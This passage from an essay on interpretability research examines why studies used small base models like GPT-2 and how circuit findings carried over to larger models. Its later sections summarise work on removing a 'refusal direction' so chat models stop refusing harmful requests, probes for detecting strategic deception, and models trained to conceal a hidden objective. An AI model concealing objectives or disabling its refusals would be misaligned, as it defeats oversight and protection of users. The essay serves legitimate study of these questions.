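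The computation needed to patch every attention head rises quickly with model size. Chinchilla 70B has 5,120 heads and about 565 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. The computation in one run grows roughly with the number of parameters, so patching every head on the same prompts would take about 20,000 times as much computation as in GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues avoided this by patching only the 45 components with the largest direct contributions. Because the final vector is a sum, they could calculate every component's direct contribution from a single run per prompt.

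Cost is a good reason to choose a small model but not an untuned one, since a chat model of the same size costs the same to run. Cost also doesn't explain the induction-head research well, because Anthropic trained all 34 models in that research from scratch.

### What outsiders could not use

Every method in the table requires access to a model's internal values, so nobody outside OpenAI could use these methods on GPT-3, whatever their budget. When outside researchers chose small models, it is therefore hard to tell whether they didn't need a frontier model or couldn't use one.

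Laboratory staff are a better test of whether small models were useful in themselves, because they could also study their own large models. Anthropic had models of up to 52 billion parameters in 2021, yet its researchers worked out the mechanism of induction heads in models with two layers and no MLPs, because they could follow the whole computation there. Google DeepMind's staff studied the internals of a 70-billion-parameter model in 2023, partly because earlier circuit research had used models far from the state of the art. So people with full access still found small models useful, but did not think they were enough.

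By the summer of 2022, hardware limited outside researchers' choice of base models more than access did. Fewer tuned models were available. BLOOMZ did not come out until that November, and the preference-trained GPT-2 models that OpenAI had published were trained only to write in a particular style or to summarize. Before 2023, outside researchers mostly could not study the internals of a general assistant like InstructGPT.

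Access to a model is also of little use if the model cannot do the task being studied. GPT-2 small was the easiest model to download and run, but Merullo and colleagues had to abandon it because it could not do their task.

### Explaining a mechanism

An explanation of how a model works can be correct even if the model performs poorly. GPT-2 XL gives Robert Millikan's field as astronomy, and a researcher can trace that mistake as easily as a right answer. Meng and colleagues offered ROME as a way to study how models store facts, and for that purpose it didn't matter whether GPT-2 XL would make a useful assistant.

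But the researchers' longer-term aims went beyond small models. Olsson and colleagues write that their goal is to reverse-engineer frontier models, "not merely 2-layer attention-only models". Wang and colleagues cite the safe deployment of AI as a motive and name scaling to larger models as a future challenge. MEMIT was meant from the start for practical uses, such as keeping search models up to date with breaking news and letting companies add knowledge about their own work. For all of these purposes, a small model is a stand-in for a larger one, and its value depends on whether the findings also hold in the larger model.

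### Choosing tasks that work

Wang and colleagues chose the name task because it "is linguistically meaningful and admits an interpretable algorithm". For causal tracing, Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL continue many prompts, kept those whose continuation contained the right object before any other capitalized word, and sampled 1,000 of them.

Researchers have to select examples to some extent, because they can't trace how a model recalls a fact that it doesn't recall. Studies of large models do this too. Lieberum and colleagues used six MMLU subjects on which Chinchilla did particularly well, and worded the end of the prompt to keep the model from splitting its prediction among several versions of the same letter. They call such adjustments "unfortunately common".

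A researcher who picks a behaviour because a simple rule describes it is more likely to find a simple mechanism. Success on such tasks therefore shows that some behaviours of GPT-2 have an explanation people can follow, but it can't be used to estimate how many do. This selection also weakens the first of the five reasons, that small base models had the behaviours researchers studied, because that was partly a result of researchers looking for behaviours those models had.

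### Whether the findings carried over

Meng and colleagues ran their factual traces on GPT-2 medium, large and XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. In every model, MLPs at the last token of the subject had a large effect. The layers where the effect peaked varied between models, as did the layers they chose to edit: layer 18 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, layers 3 to 8 of 28 in GPT-J, and layers 6 to 10 of 44 in GPT-NeoX-20B, so anyone who moves to a new model has to run the trace again.

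GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B also showed stronger effects from attention in the first layers at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention may play a larger role in storing facts in these models, or that a network with fewer layers may have to gather the parts of a name in just one or two layers. In a later test on GPT-J with 501 facts, severing attention at that token barely changed the pattern, which favours the second explanation. The comparison across models used the same prompts as for GPT-2 XL, minus those the larger models would have answered differently, so it covers only facts that GPT-2 XL could also recall.

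Wang and colleagues did a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium on the name task. A few heads again had most of the direct effect on the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names, which suggested more complex behaviour. Merullo and colleagues analysed the same model in full and found every component of the original circuit, with what they call minor differences, though one seems fairly large. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right answer, whereas head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model choose the right answer. This head mattered more to the logit difference than any other.

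Merullo and colleagues then compared this circuit with the one for coloured objects. A typical prompt mentions a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, 25 (78 per cent) mattered for both. In the colour task, some heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice, and mover heads copy the answer. The tasks differ in the step between these two. The name task uses inhibition heads to steer the movers' attention away from the wrong name, whereas the colour task uses three "content gatherer" heads to steer it towards the right colour. Blocking the gatherers' attention to the question lowered accuracy to 35 per cent, about what guessing among three colours would give. Blocking the same attention in three random heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9 per cent.

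The inhibition heads were also active on the colour task, but they spread their signal over all three colours, so it didn't help. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave more like the one for names, and accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent. This is better evidence than the overlap, because they used what they knew about one task to decide what to change in another. The 78 per cent overlap depends on a cut-off at the top 2 per cent of heads, and they say they have no exact way to measure overlap. Both tasks also consist of copying one item from a short list. By contrast, they note that a published circuit for comparing numbers in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads or specific behaviours with the circuit for names.

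In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues studied how Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters performed several simple tasks, including the name task, over 300 billion tokens of training. Abilities appeared after similar amounts of training at each size. Individual heads gained and lost roles during training, but the overall procedure stayed the same and often reappeared in models of other sizes. A statement such as "head 9.6 is a name mover" therefore holds for one model at one point in training, while "some late heads copy names" is much more likely to hold elsewhere.

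Interpretability methods still worked on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but the explanations they produced were incomplete. Lieberum and colleagues found that 32 attention heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80 per cent of the positive direct effect on the correct letter in multiple-choice questions. Some of these heads attend from the end of the prompt to the correct answer's letter and copy it, much as a name mover head copies a name. The researchers could compress these heads' queries, keys and values to three dimensions without loss on ordinary questions. The queries and keys seemed to encode a position in the list, such as "third option", but this explained the heads' behaviour only partly when random letters replaced A, B, C and D. The researchers also could not explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

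Other findings did not carry over well. Induction heads mattered less for few-shot learning in larger models, and MEMIT handled 2,000 edits in batches far worse on Llama 3 than on GPT-J. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes that researchers should not assume a finding will or won't carry over to a new setting. In its experiments, heads selected on symbolic prompts partly carried over to prompts in ordinary language. However, both kinds of prompt required a yes or a no, so they may share only the last step of producing the answer.

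### Behaviours that required tuned models

GPT-2 does not refuse requests in any consistent way, so nobody could have used it to study how chat models refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used 13 open-weight chat models with about 2 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged the residual stream over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a candidate direction. With r as that direction scaled to length one, they removed it from every residual-stream vector x:

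x′ = x − (r · x) r

The models then mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones.

This experiment helps separate the five reasons. Like the work on GPT-2, it needed the model's weights and many forward passes but no human raters. Once chat models were available to download, researchers applied the same methods to them. Low compute requirements and automatic scoring therefore cannot be why the earlier work used base models. The availability of models and the researchers' choice of question explain that better.

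Models may have some ability to refuse before tuning. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues found that some recent base models also refuse harmful requests, though less often, and that a direction taken from the chat version can change how often they do. But recent training data contains a lot of text written by chatbots, which may explain these refusals. In the first LLaMA model, whose data predates ChatGPT, tuning appeared to add a different mechanism. So there is little reason to think a base model from 2019 could have replaced a tuned one in studies of refusal.

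Research on deception has also relied on tuned models, because it usually needs a model that can play a role and pursue a goal over a conversation. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). The probes separated honest from deceptive answers, in tests that included concealing insider trading, with an area under the curve of 0.96 to 0.999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

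To study hidden objectives, researchers have had to train a model to have one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it had learned that reward models favour, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. This supports the view that access matters a great deal, but the successful teams also searched the training data and tested the model's behaviour, so interpretability alone does not explain their success. It is also unclear whether a planted objective resembles one that arises by accident.

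*The Model Organism Lottery* and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* continued this kind of work in 2026. A small model can be enough if it has had the right training, since the smallest chat models in the refusal study were close to GPT-2 XL in size.

### The dispute over small-model research

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie rejected most of the reasons people give for expecting interpretability to make AI safer. He argued that existing methods could not detect deception, which is one of the most important proposed uses of interpretability, that other approaches to the problem looked more promising, and that partial explanations could give developers a false sense of control. He was criticizing the whole field, but the argument is a particular problem for work on small base models. Because GPT-2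 has no strategy to conceal, success on it cannot show that a method would detect a concealed strategy in another model.

Some early researchers later moved in a similar direction, including Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the papers on induction heads and Chinchilla. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why their team gave up trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They now start from a safety problem, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first, even if that means only prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. Unlike Segerie, they think interpretability is useful. They leave room for exploratory research, but want researchers to check regularly whether it helps with anything.

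Wang and colleagues had already defended studying narrow cases by comparing them to model organisms in biology. Studying one species closely can reveal things that hold for many others, and they expected the same from studying one task in one model. (By 2026, AI researchers more often used "model organism" for a model deliberately trained to have some bad trait.) In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI argues for still trying to understand networks completely, and he thinks the field is making progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. His team's evidence comes from small transformers trained with most of their weights at zero, which leaves far fewer connections to explain.

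The biological comparison holds up better for methods than for findings. Activation patching and the decomposition of the final vector worked on a model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small. Findings about particular layers and heads had to be tested again each time, and sometimes did not hold up. Segerie's objection about deception also still stands for base models, since the later progress on deception came from tuned ones. But small cases can show when a method is misleading, a use that the pragmatic argument can easily undervalue. Zhang and Nanda could tell that noise disrupts the name movers, and so may distort causal tracing, only because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the name movers normally do.
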